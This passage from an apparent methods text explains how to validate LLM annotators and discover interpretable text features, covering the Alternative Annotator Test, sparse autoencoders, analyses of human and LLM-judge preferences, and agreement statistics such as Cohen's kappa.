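$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d_j = \rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the differences for single texts. A strongly negative value favours the LLM.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 comments as angry or not. With three people and two possible answers, a person beats the LLM only on comments where all three people agree and the LLM doesn't. The LLM beats a person where that person disagrees with everyone else. Say the LLM contradicts a unanimous verdict on 8 comments, and joins the majority against Ana on 4, against Ben on 7 and against Chloe on 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results are:

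| Person left out | Person does better | LLM does better | $\bar d_j$ | $t_j$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 0.04 | −1.74 | 0.043 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 0.01 | −2.31 | 0.011 |
| Chloe | 8 | 20 | −0.12 | −4.25 | below 0.001 |

Running several tests raises the risk of a false success, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. Here the correction sets thresholds of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the p-values, ordered from smallest to largest. The tests for Chloe and Ben succeed and the one for Ana fails, so $\omega$ is 2/3 and the LLM passes. With $\varepsilon = 0$, none of the tests would succeed, so the verdict can depend on the margin $\varepsilon$, which the analyst chooses.

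To compare LLMs with each other, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^f$ over all the people. In the example this gives 92%, the estimated probability that the LLM's answer is as good as or better than a randomly chosen person's. Ties count in the LLM's favour, so 92% here means only that the LLM contradicted a unanimous verdict on 8 comments out of 100.

In their experiments with six LLMs and four kinds of prompt, at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets.

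### What a pass leaves open

An annotator can pass these tests without reading the texts. Suppose only 5 of 100 comments are angry, all three people label every comment correctly, and a program always answers "no". The program does worse than each person on 5 comments and equally well on 95, so $\bar d_j$ is 0.05 and, with a margin of 0.1, $t_j$ is −2.28 for each person. The program therefore passes all three tests. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which analysts should use for rare features.

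The test also treats the other people's answers as the standard. If crowdworkers wrongly label harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, an LLM that has learned the same bias will match their labels and pass.

A language model can pass a test on a set of features without judging each one reliably. For example, in *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 38 features of ten texts together, so good answers to easy questions ("Does the speaker mention the boy?") could make up for bad answers to a difficult one.

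The original test needs people who each label many texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs, so the individual tests had too little statistical power for the winning rate to be informative. The paper therefore reports only the average probability that the LLM does at least as well as a person.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every text. The new test repeatedly draws a sample of texts with, say, three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the LLM's, and measures how much the agreement among the labels changes. At the standard panel size, the LLM may lower the agreement by at most a tenth of the human disagreement, $0.1\,(1 - R_h)$, where $R_h$ is the agreement among people. If $R_h$ is 0.6, this margin is 0.04. The program that always answers "no" would fail, because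 the people in that example agree perfectly and the margin is therefore zero.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where people agree at least fairly well ($R_h$ of 0.2 or more). They suggest testing each group of annotators separately if the groups' views matter, because an LLM can pass the test while misrepresenting a minority of the annotators.

### Prompts, scales and model versions

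Whether a language model is a good annotator can depend on the prompt. Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When they chose the best of five kinds of prompt for each combination, 95 passed.

Urrutia and colleagues found larger differences between prompts when they asked ChatGPT directly whether pupils' answers were incoherent. With a simple prompt, 19.7% of the answers it flagged were incoherent. Flagging answers at random would have worked about as well, since 20.1% of all answers in the test were incoherent. When the prompt included four worked examples and told ChatGPT to ask and answer its own follow-up questions first, 51.7% of the flagged answers were incoherent.

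Trying many prompts can also make an annotator look better than it is. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading in economics and medicine, ran the Alternative Annotator Test on 5,787 combinations, and 42% passed. At least one combination passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria. But the study tried about 56 combinations per criterion, so some may have passed by chance. An analyst should test the chosen prompt again on new texts. Choosing a prompt because it produces a striking final result is worse, and researchers call this kind of problem "LLM hacking".

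A scale from 1 to 5 adds another difficulty, because the numbers have no fixed meaning. The model may give most emails a 4 for politeness with one prompt and a 3 with another. A linear regression also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the annotator may not do. Describing each level in words, as Barlier and Skrlj do, makes the answers easier to check.

Changing the model can change the feature even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose one version of an LLM labels 10% of comments as angry and its successor labels 14% of the same comments as angry. An analyst who used the old version for last year's comments and the new one for this year's would report a 40% rise in anger even if the comments were no angrier. Urrutia and colleagues name the version of ChatGPT they used, from 23 March 2023, but a company can withdraw a version at any time. An open model such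 as Flan-T5 avoids this problem because the analyst can keep a copy. Otherwise, the analyst can label a sample of texts with both versions to measure the difference.

### Spillover from one feature to another

An LLM asked whether a text has one feature may base its answer on another. Benara and colleagues tested several LLMs on 54 sets of texts, with one yes-or-no question per set. Average accuracy was fairly high, but on "Is the input about math research?" it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and contained numbers and formulas, so the LLMs answered "yes" for most of them.

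A general good impression can spill over in the same way. Psychologists call this the halo effect when it happens to people. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how correct they are, and an LLM annotator rates the answers for politeness and clarity. If correct answers impress the annotator, part of their correctness ends up in both ratings:

$$z_1 = c_1 + 0.5\,g \qquad z_2 = c_2 + 0.5\,g$$

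Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the true politeness and clarity, and $g$ is correctness. If the three are unrelated and have equal variance, a regression of the reward score on the two ratings gives each rating a coefficient of 1/3, although neither politeness nor clarity affects the score. Adding correctness to the regression would remove these false effects, if the analyst has thought of it and can measure it well.

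Asking all the questions in one prompt may increase the spillover, since the model's earlier answers are in its context when it generates the later ones, but it saves money because the model processes the text only once. Oda and colleagues put a whole set of questions into each prompt, while CHiLL and QA-Emb use a separate query for each question. An analyst can test whether combining the questions increases spillover by asking them both ways for a few hundred texts and comparing the correlations between features.

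### Annotators that share the explained model's mistakes

If a question nearly repeats the output being explained, its answer can predict that output without explaining it. For example, "Is this comment toxic?" would predict a toxicity classifier's scores well, but a reader would still not know what makes the classifier label a comment toxic. McInerney and colleagues give the similar example of predicting a patient's death from the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" They recommend questions that differ from the prediction and that a person can verify in the text, such as whether a patient has an enlarged heart.

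Circularity is harder to notice when the question is sensible but the annotator and the explained model are the same or closely related. Suppose both misread harmless idioms such as "this queue is killing me". The explained model flags all of them as toxic and otherwise flags 10% of comments, whether they are angry or not:

| Comments | Number | Flagged as toxic | Angry according to people | Angry according to the annotator |
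|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless idioms | 100 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Angry comments | 90 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Other comments | 810 | 81 | No | No |

By the annotator's labels, the model being explained flags 57% of angry comments (109 of 190) and 10% of the rest, so anger seems to be a strong cause of high toxicity scores. By the people's labels, it flags 10% of angry comments and 20% of the rest. The explanation based on the annotator's labels is therefore wrong, even though those labels predict the flags well.

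The Alternative Annotator Test offers little protection here because it counts an annotator's mistakes without checking whether they fall on the same texts as the explained model's mistakes. This annotator is right about 90% of the comments. It would probably pass with a margin of 0.1 if individual people were also right about 90% but made their mistakes at random.

Using an annotator from a different company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because language models learn from similar texts. Peled-Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the features and as one of the models they explained. They found that three companies' models agreed with each other more than people did about which speakers had dementia, and they mention shared training data as a possible reason. It is safer to have people label a sample that includes many texts on which the explained model gave surprising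 outputs, then check whether the explanation still holds with their labels.

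## Finding features nobody specified in advance

The methods described so far measure only features that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives high scores to comments that mention hospitals. An analyst who measures only anger and length will not notice this. A regression on those two features will leave the high scores unexplained or, if comments about hospitals tend to be angry, attribute them to anger. Measuring more features helps only if one of them captures mentions of hospitals.

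Discovery methods search the texts for candidate features. The older method, the topic model, groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. An analyst reads a group's most typical words, such as "nurse", "ward" and "surgery", and names the group. Blodgett and colleagues used a related model to find their four vocabularies of tweets. Topic models are good at finding subjects, but they often miss properties such as condescension, which people can express in almost any vocabulary. Newer methods have a language model describe in words how texts differ.

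### Proposing differences and testing them

The most direct way to find features nobody specified in advance is to show a language model two groups of texts and ask how they differ. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong et al., 2023) develops this into a method called D5. For a toxicity classifier, the groups could be comments with high scores and comments with low scores.

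1. A program puts samples from both groups into a prompt, together with the purpose of the research, and a language model proposes differences, such as "mentions a hospital".
2. A second language model checks whether each description fits each of many texts that were not in the prompt.
3. For each description $h$, the program computes $V(h)$, the share of texts in A that fit it minus the share in B.
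4. A statistical test decides whether $V(h)$ is larger than chance would explain.

The test has to allow for the number of descriptions tested. Suppose the model proposes 40, and "mentions a hospital" fits 15% of 500 new comments from A and 10% of 500 from B. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would still occur about 2% of the time. That would be convincing if only one description were tested, but among 40 that do not distinguish the groups, about two would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.125% here, so "mentions a hospital" fails. With 2,000 comments in each group, the same gap would pass easily.

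Zhong and colleagues collected 675 problems from fields such as business, health and the humanities, and found that stating the purpose of the research made the proposals more relevant. The weak point is step 1, because a description that the language model doesn't propose is never tested.

### Sparse autoencoders on embeddings

A sparse autoencoder can search a whole collection at once. It starts from embeddings, such as those of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into 1,536 numbers that mean nothing individually. The autoencoder rewrites an embedding $e$ as a list $z$ in which only a few units are active (not zero), and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

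$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,e + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$. Because each text can use only a few units, the error is smallest if each unit stands for something that many texts share, and such a unit is often easy to name. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, also splits embeddings into directions, but it uses every direction for every text, so one direction tends to mix several properties.

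Movva, Peng and colleagues turned this into a discovery method, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025).

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the texts.
2. A regression that sets most coefficients to zero selects the units that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.
3. A language model compares texts in which a unit is strongly active with texts in which it is not, and writes a short name for the unit.
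4. An LLM annotator looks for the named feature in held-out texts (texts set aside from the earlier steps), and a second regression tests whether it predicts the outcome there.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, cite two of its findings: headlines that mention surprise or shock got more engagement, and restaurant reviews that mention food safety gave lower ratings. The units can be very specific. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples from speeches in the US Congress. One unit stood for the national debt, and another stood for people named Katie or Kathryn, a feature that nobody would have listed in advance and few people would want to include.

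### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to choices between two answers, which companies use to train reward models. They subtracted the embedding of answer B from that of answer A and trained the autoencoder on the difference. The autoencoder has 32 units, of which about four are active for each pair. A unit's value is positive if A has more of the property it represents and negative if B does.

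To measure how a feature affects the choice, they use the pairs in which its unit is active and fit

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the unit's value is positive and 0 if it is negative, and $x$ is the difference in length, which they control for because people often favour longer answers. The change in win rate is the average change in this probability when $D$ goes from 0 to 1. The order of the answers is random, so a change of −31 points means that an answer with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time against an equally long answer without it.

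Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. These are some of the features they found in five of them:

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes from Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Practical steps rather than advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
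| HH-RLHF (a 2022 dataset for training assistants) | Direct advice rather than clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM (conversations about contested topics) | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion (−14) |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Anecdotes or encouragement (+10) | – |

The other two datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. Movva and colleagues had an LLM annotator look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and found that the datasets partly contradict each other. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A company that mixes these datasets to train one model could therefore reward and punish the same behaviour.

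When the researchers read the examples behind the finding on sustainability, they found that the answers mentioned it where it was irrelevant to the question. The autoencoder had only the answers, so it could not distinguish an irrelevant mention from a useful one. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the finding, because three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

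The features a method can discover also depend on how the answers differ. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, no method can discover from them whether people prefer politeness. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with instructions to express diverse values, and the features were about content.

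Good evidence supports the LMArena finding on refusals. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal unit had its largest values, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its accuracy on other tests stayed about the same. The original votes on those pairs had evidently made the reward model unsafe.

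Across the datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), where the features did only a little better than guessing.

### What language models reward as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model to choose the better of two answers, and researchers have mostly tested these judges for biases they already suspected, such as a preference for long answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for biases that nobody had suspected. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They left out questions with one correct answer, because correctness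 would determine which answer the judge preferred.

They compared five ways of producing 32 features. Two apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the answers' embeddings. A third trains a larger autoencoder with 128 units and keeps the 32 that best predict the judge's choices. The last two are supervised. They train a neural network to predict the judge's choices, then apply PCA or an autoencoder to one of its inner layers.

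| Method | Features with a confirmed name | AUROC, GPT-5.1 | AUROC, Claude | AUROC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 units selected | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The plain autoencoder gave more than four times as many nameable features as PCA and predicted the choices almost as well. The supervised methods predicted far better, but a reader could understand at most six of their 32 features. For GPT-5.1, they beat guessing by 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the best unsupervised method. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges' choices depend nonlinearly on the embeddings. But some of the gain may come from the user's question, which only the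 supervised network received.

The 18 named features were used to compare the judges with the people who had originally chosen between the answers. Each judge agreed with the people on about 70% of the pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. On a feature for fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing, the change in win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people, and on a related feature for sensitive requests it was about four points lower for Claude. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and openness to uncertainty. People were also less averse than the judges, by at least seven points, to answers that talk about personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy.

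The smaller gaps could be due to chance. With four of 32 units active per pair, an average feature is active in about 3,500 pairs, so the gap between a judge and people has a standard error of nearly two points. With 18 features and three judges, there are 54 comparisons, and one or two would show a four-point gap by chance. Gaps of six or seven points are less likely to be due to chance, and an earlier study had already found that language models favour refusals more than people do.

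GPT-5.1 also chose answers by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred OpenAI's answer and people did not, and Wedgwood and colleagues think this explains part of the preference. The explanation applies only where OpenAI's answer refused the request, because GPT-5.1 chooses answers that fulfil harmful requests less often than people do.

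The results for specialised forums are less certain. On 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments about academia and law, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Wedgwood and colleagues explain this by differences in taste. For example, Reddit users liked legal advice that recommended lawsuits or surveillance technology, while GPT-5.1 tended to choose clarifications and formal processes. But mislabelling which comment had won would produce the same result, and it would be worth ruling this out before accepting their explanation.

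Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use a language model instead of an autoencoder in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*. It reads chosen and rejected answers, lists the concepts that distinguish them, and scores each pair on every concept. A regression then gives each concept an effect that all domains share and an adjustment for each domain $d$:

$$\beta_{j,d} = \beta_j + \delta_{j,d}$$

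If a judge rewards caution everywhere but especially in medical answers, caution gets a positive $\beta_j$ and a positive $\delta_{j,d}$ for medicine. Wedgwood and colleagues, by contrast, trained one autoencoder on their mixed dataset and separate ones for the two forums, which makes it harder to compare the same feature across domains. Calderon and colleagues covered eight domains and twelve sources of preferences, including people, LLM judges and reward models. When they told a language model to follow the concepts that a judge seemed to favour, the judge preferred the resulting answers, which would be unlikely if the explanations had only fitted chance patterns.

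### Collecting reasons from pairwise comparisons

A simpler method is to ask a language model to read a whole collection and list the important features, but the model may overlook some. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) gives the model only two texts at a time.

1. A language model compares many pairs of texts. For each pair, it names the features on which they differ and says which text has more of each.
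2. Another call to a language model groups the differently worded features into a shared list.
3. A statistical model estimates a score for every text on every feature.
4. The program drops features whose scores are too uncertain and fits the model again.

The statistical model in step 3 also uses the features that the language model did not mention, since people and programs alike tend to pass over small differences. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two texts' true scores on feature $k$. The probability that the language model cites the feature is

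$$P(\text{cited}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta) + \gamma_k\big)$$

The term $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ is a smooth version of the absolute value of $\Delta$, so citation becomes more likely as the texts differ more in either direction. The constant $\gamma_k$ allows for features that the language model mentions unusually often or rarely. If it cites the feature, it names the first text as the stronger one with probability

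$$P(\text{first wins} \mid \text{cited}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

where $\beta$ captures a bias towards the text in first position.

Suppose the feature is experience with open-source software, $\gamma_k$ is −2 and $\beta$ is 0.2. For two equally experienced applicants, the language model cites the feature 21% of the time, and when it does, it favours the first applicant 55% of the time. If the first applicant scores 2 higher on the feature, the model cites it 50% of the time, and when it does, it favours that applicant 90% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed citations and verdicts most probable.

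To test the method, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a job in software security. They planted features such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school. The methods were supposed to find 16 of these features.

| Method | Planted features found | Features reported | Reported features that track just one planted feature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reasons and choice model | 16 | 21 | 16 | $3.45 |
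| One model reads all the letters | 13 | 21 | 13 | $0.26 |
| The same, with averaged scores | 13 | 21 | 14 | $3.42 |
| Several models read samples | 12 | 23 | 11 | $2.35 |
| Pairwise reasons, averaged LLM scores | 16 | 32 | 14 | $6.55 |

Additional scoring did not recover the three features that a single reader had missed, because the reader (GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort) had never proposed them. The pairwise comparisons are enough to find all 16 (last row). The statistical model mainly removes features that don't correspond to anything in particular and separates the remaining ones. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers had made the planted features almost independent of each other, whereas real applicants with more experience also tend to have more certificates and better-known employers.

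The advantage was small on real texts. Arnaudo and colleagues ran the method on 300 exchanges from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. It found 29 features, of which 16 passed the reliability check, including concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. A language model then scored new replies on those 16 features, and a regression on the scores picked the persuasive reply in 62% of 800 held-out pairs. Length alone reached 59%, and features that a language model had proposed without seeing the exchanges reached 61%. The margins of error were about three points either way, so the prediction test does not show that looking at the data helped. The method did produce a more varied list, since the features proposed without data overlapped heavily.

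Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also have a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, and condense these into 10 or 15 named dimensions. They use the reasons only to find the dimensions. To score the options, they ask a language model about each dimension directly and allow "negligible difference" as an answer, so they don't need to model what the reasons leave out. They tested the results on about 900 people, who chose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. A model of each person's preferences predicted new choices better when it favoured the discovered dimensions, and better still after the person had corrected its descriptions of their taste. Such corrections are possible only when explaining people's choices, because an analyst can't ask a classifier to correct an explanation.

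### Names that fit only the extreme examples

A language model that names a unit is usually given the texts in which the unit is most active, and the name may not fit the others. For example, a unit's five strongest examples might all be refusals, while most of its weaker values come from short or hesitant answers. "Refuses the request" would then be a poor description of the unit, even though it fits all five examples.

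Wedgwood and colleagues' check does not rule this out. They named each unit using the five pairs with the largest values and tested the name on 100 other pairs with large values. But they calculated the change in win rate from every pair in which the unit was active, however weakly. The claim that the judges favour concreteness is therefore based mostly on pairs for which they did not test the name.

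The remedy is to test names on the unit's whole range. Movva and colleagues drew 300 random pairs in which the unit was active, asked a language model which answer had more of the named feature, and correlated its replies with the unit's values. On average, 19.6 of 32 names had a statistically significant correlation after Bonferroni correction, compared with 4.9 for PCA. However, with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to be significant, and a name with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the unit's values. The average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore describe the names as a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of values.

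Dugan and colleagues apply a stricter standard to the units in a detector of machine-written text. They sort documents into bins by how active a unit is, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive, and a language model names the unit after seeing examples from every bin. The model then has to place 50 documents in the right bins using only the name. For their main results, they keep only units for which the predicted and true bins have a rank correlation of at least 0.7. For one version of the detector, this lowered the AUROC on new texts only slightly, from 0.959 to 0.953.

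Another solution is to use the unit only to name a feature, then have an LLM annotator check every text for that feature. The regression uses the annotator's answers, so it doesn't matter if the name describes the unit only loosely.

### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different units. A language model may still find a plausible name for each unit. An analyst who trains only one autoencoder can't tell which features would also have appeared with a different seed.

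Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same data from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing only the random seed. They counted a unit as reappearing in another run if that run had a unit with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many units reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

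The units that rarely returned were mostly about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable units. They also mattered less individually, since removing them barely affected GPT-2's predictions. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of the embedding space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that region differently. In a chatbot study, for example, one run might produce a single unit for refusals, while another might produce separate units for refusals based on moral objections and refusals due to missing knowledge. A claim about refusals in general would then be safer than a claim about any single unit.

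The remedy is to train several autoencoders with different random seeds and report only the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the most reproducible units of several runs. After brief additional training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the data about as well as ordinary ones.

Their figure of 75% may not apply to the methods in this section, because their autoencoders each had 16,384 units and worked on GPT-2's internal representations of individual tokens. Using fewer units could make the results more or less stable. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF with different seeds and report that a feature from one run generally had a close match in the other. But they give five examples and no overall match rate, and some of the matches are loose, such as "questions the user's intentions and motives" paired with a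 feature about asking questions or expressing confusion. An autoencoder with only 32 units and ready-made embeddings takes little compute to train, so an analyst can do ten runs and measure the match rate directly.

### Discovering and testing on the same texts

Testing a feature on the same texts that suggested it makes the feature look better than it is. A language model given three angry comments about parking among the high-scoring examples may propose parking as a feature, and a test that includes those comments will favour the feature even if the pattern is a coincidence.

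An analyst can guard against this by dividing the texts into three parts before starting, using one to find and name features, a second to decide which ones to keep, and a third, which nobody has looked at, to estimate their effects. The second and third parts need to be separate because the features with the largest estimated effects are often those whose estimates were too high by chance. Suppose 32 features have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of two points. The largest estimate will typically be more than four points from zero, but an estimate of the same feature's effect from a fresh sample would usually be closer to zero.

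A random split can fail if the texts are not independent. The reboot messages that distorted the pager study would have appeared in both parts of a random split, and "critical" would have passed the test as an anger word. It is safer to keep all texts by one author, or from one conversation, in the same part.

Unlike supervised methods, autoencoders trained without the outcome, such as Movva and colleagues', can't adapt to chance patterns in the votes. Wedgwood and colleagues trained their network on 80% of the pairs and tested its features on 20%, but they didn't state that these were the 20% withheld from training. If they were not, the AUROC values of 0.81 to 0.84 are too high.

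### Discovering a concept and detecting one

Sparse autoencoders have lost some of their appeal because of two large evaluations from 2025, which Peng and colleagues summarise. The first used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using an autoencoder's units did no better than those using the language model's representation directly. The second covered 500 concepts, and found that logistic regression and prompting a language model both worked better than an autoencoder for detecting them. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

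Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. In each task the researchers already knew the concept, and an autoencoder's units can't contain more information about it than the representation they came from. A classifier for basketball players doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, but an autoencoder gives them a list of candidate concepts. The same five researchers developed HypotheSAEs, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

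The distinction seems right, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best discovery tool, because language models can also propose candidate features. Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles behind people's choices. Of 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from prompting significantly predicted the choices. Prompting did not identify LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers, but the two methods did equally well on PKU-SafeRLHF. Arnaudo and colleagues' cover letters would also be a good test for autoencoders because the right answers are known, but their comparison did not include an autoencoder.

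The negative results do matter for the step after discovery. If a unit is a poor detector of the concept it is named after, a regression on the unit's values will give a poor estimate of the concept's effect. This is another reason to use the autoencoder to find candidate features and an LLM annotator to measure them.

Dugan and colleagues' detector is a partial exception to the negative results. On one set of new texts, a classifier built from well-named units reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.856 for a neural detector trained on the same documents. But those units came from the original language model, not the neural detector, so the classifier performs better without explaining the neural detector. When the researchers trained autoencoders on the neural detector itself, the resulting classifier scored 0.824 on the same texts. This second classifier is more useful for understanding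 why the neural detector fails on new texts, because it has largely the same weakness.

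## Checking that a feature measures what its name says

An analyst can name any column of numbers "anger", whether it comes from a word list, an LLM annotator or an autoencoder. To check whether the name fits, the analyst can test the measurement's reliability by repeating it on the same texts, and its validity by comparing it with other evidence about anger.

### Repeating the measurement

The easiest check is to run an annotator twice on a few hundred texts and compare the answers. A word count will always give the same answers, but an LLM annotator may not, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Reducing the randomness makes the answers nearly identical, but the annotator can still make the same mistakes each time.

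Rewording the prompt is a harder test. Similar questions such as "Is the writer angry?" and "Does the comment contain anger?" could get different answers for the same text. For "My brother is furious with the landlord", the answer could be "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The analyst can find what the question left unspecified by reading the texts on which the answers differ.

The equivalent test for a word list is to compare its results with those of another list for the same category. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2019) compared five ready-made sentiment tools on economic news. The tools overlapped little, so a conclusion about the tone of the news could depend on which tool a researcher chose.

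Reliability also limits validity. Suppose two equally good prompts give the scores $z$ and $z'$, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true value $c$. Then

$$r(z, c) = \sqrt{r(z, z')}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.49, each correlates at 0.7 with the anger in the texts. This is the best case. Two prompts for the same LLM probably share some errors, which raise $r(z,z')$ without bringing either score closer to the truth.

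When several people rate the same texts, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts rather than between raters. When Lin and Morency had six people rate lines from *Friends* on LIWC's categories, the correlation averaged 0.686, which is moderate by the usual rule of thumb (0.5 to 0.75).

### Cohen's kappa and rare features

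For yes-or-no features, the percentage of texts on which two annotators agree can be misleading. Suppose two people label 100 comments:

| | Second person: angry | Second person: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: angry | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| First person: not angry | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Two people who label 100 comments as angry or not angry agree on 90 of them, but 88 of those are comments that neither called angry. They agree on only two of the 12 comments that at least one of them called angry.

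Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two people who hand out the same numbers of labels at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is $0.07 \times 0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.93 \approx 0.87$, so kappa is $(0.90-0.87)/(1-0.87) \approx 0.23$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two people had instead agreed on 45 angry and 45 calm comments and disagreed on the other ten, they would also have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8. A program that always answers "no", which can pass the Alternative Annotator Test when a feature is rare, gets a kappa of 0.

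Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful, if the feature is rare. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of angry comments and 95% of calm ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of comments however common anger is. But kappa is 0.81 if half of the comments are angry, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Requiring a fixed minimum kappa, such as 0.6, would therefore mean rejecting these annotators' labels for rare features and accepting them for common ones.

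It helps to publish the whole two-by-two table and the agreement on positive cases, which is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positive labels (4/14 = 29% in the example). To get more positive cases to compare, an analyst can also add comments that are likely to be angry, but kappa then describes the enriched sample and not the original collection.

### Checks on validity

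Content validity means that a measurement includes the right things. A formality score that counts only contractions misses slang, greetings and half-finished sentences. To find such gaps, the analyst can list the ways people express the construct and look for each one in the lexicon or prompt. The analyst can then read real matches to find any that don't belong.

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) describes a word list meant to measure how certain speakers sound in interviews. The list counted "certain" in "a certain body" as confidence. It also counted "sort of clear" as confidence, because it had no entries for hedges such as "sort of" and "almost". Among 547 sentences by the investor Ray Dalio that the list marked as certain, an LLM classified 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. Chen had no human labels, so some of these 223 disagreements may be the LLM's mistakes.

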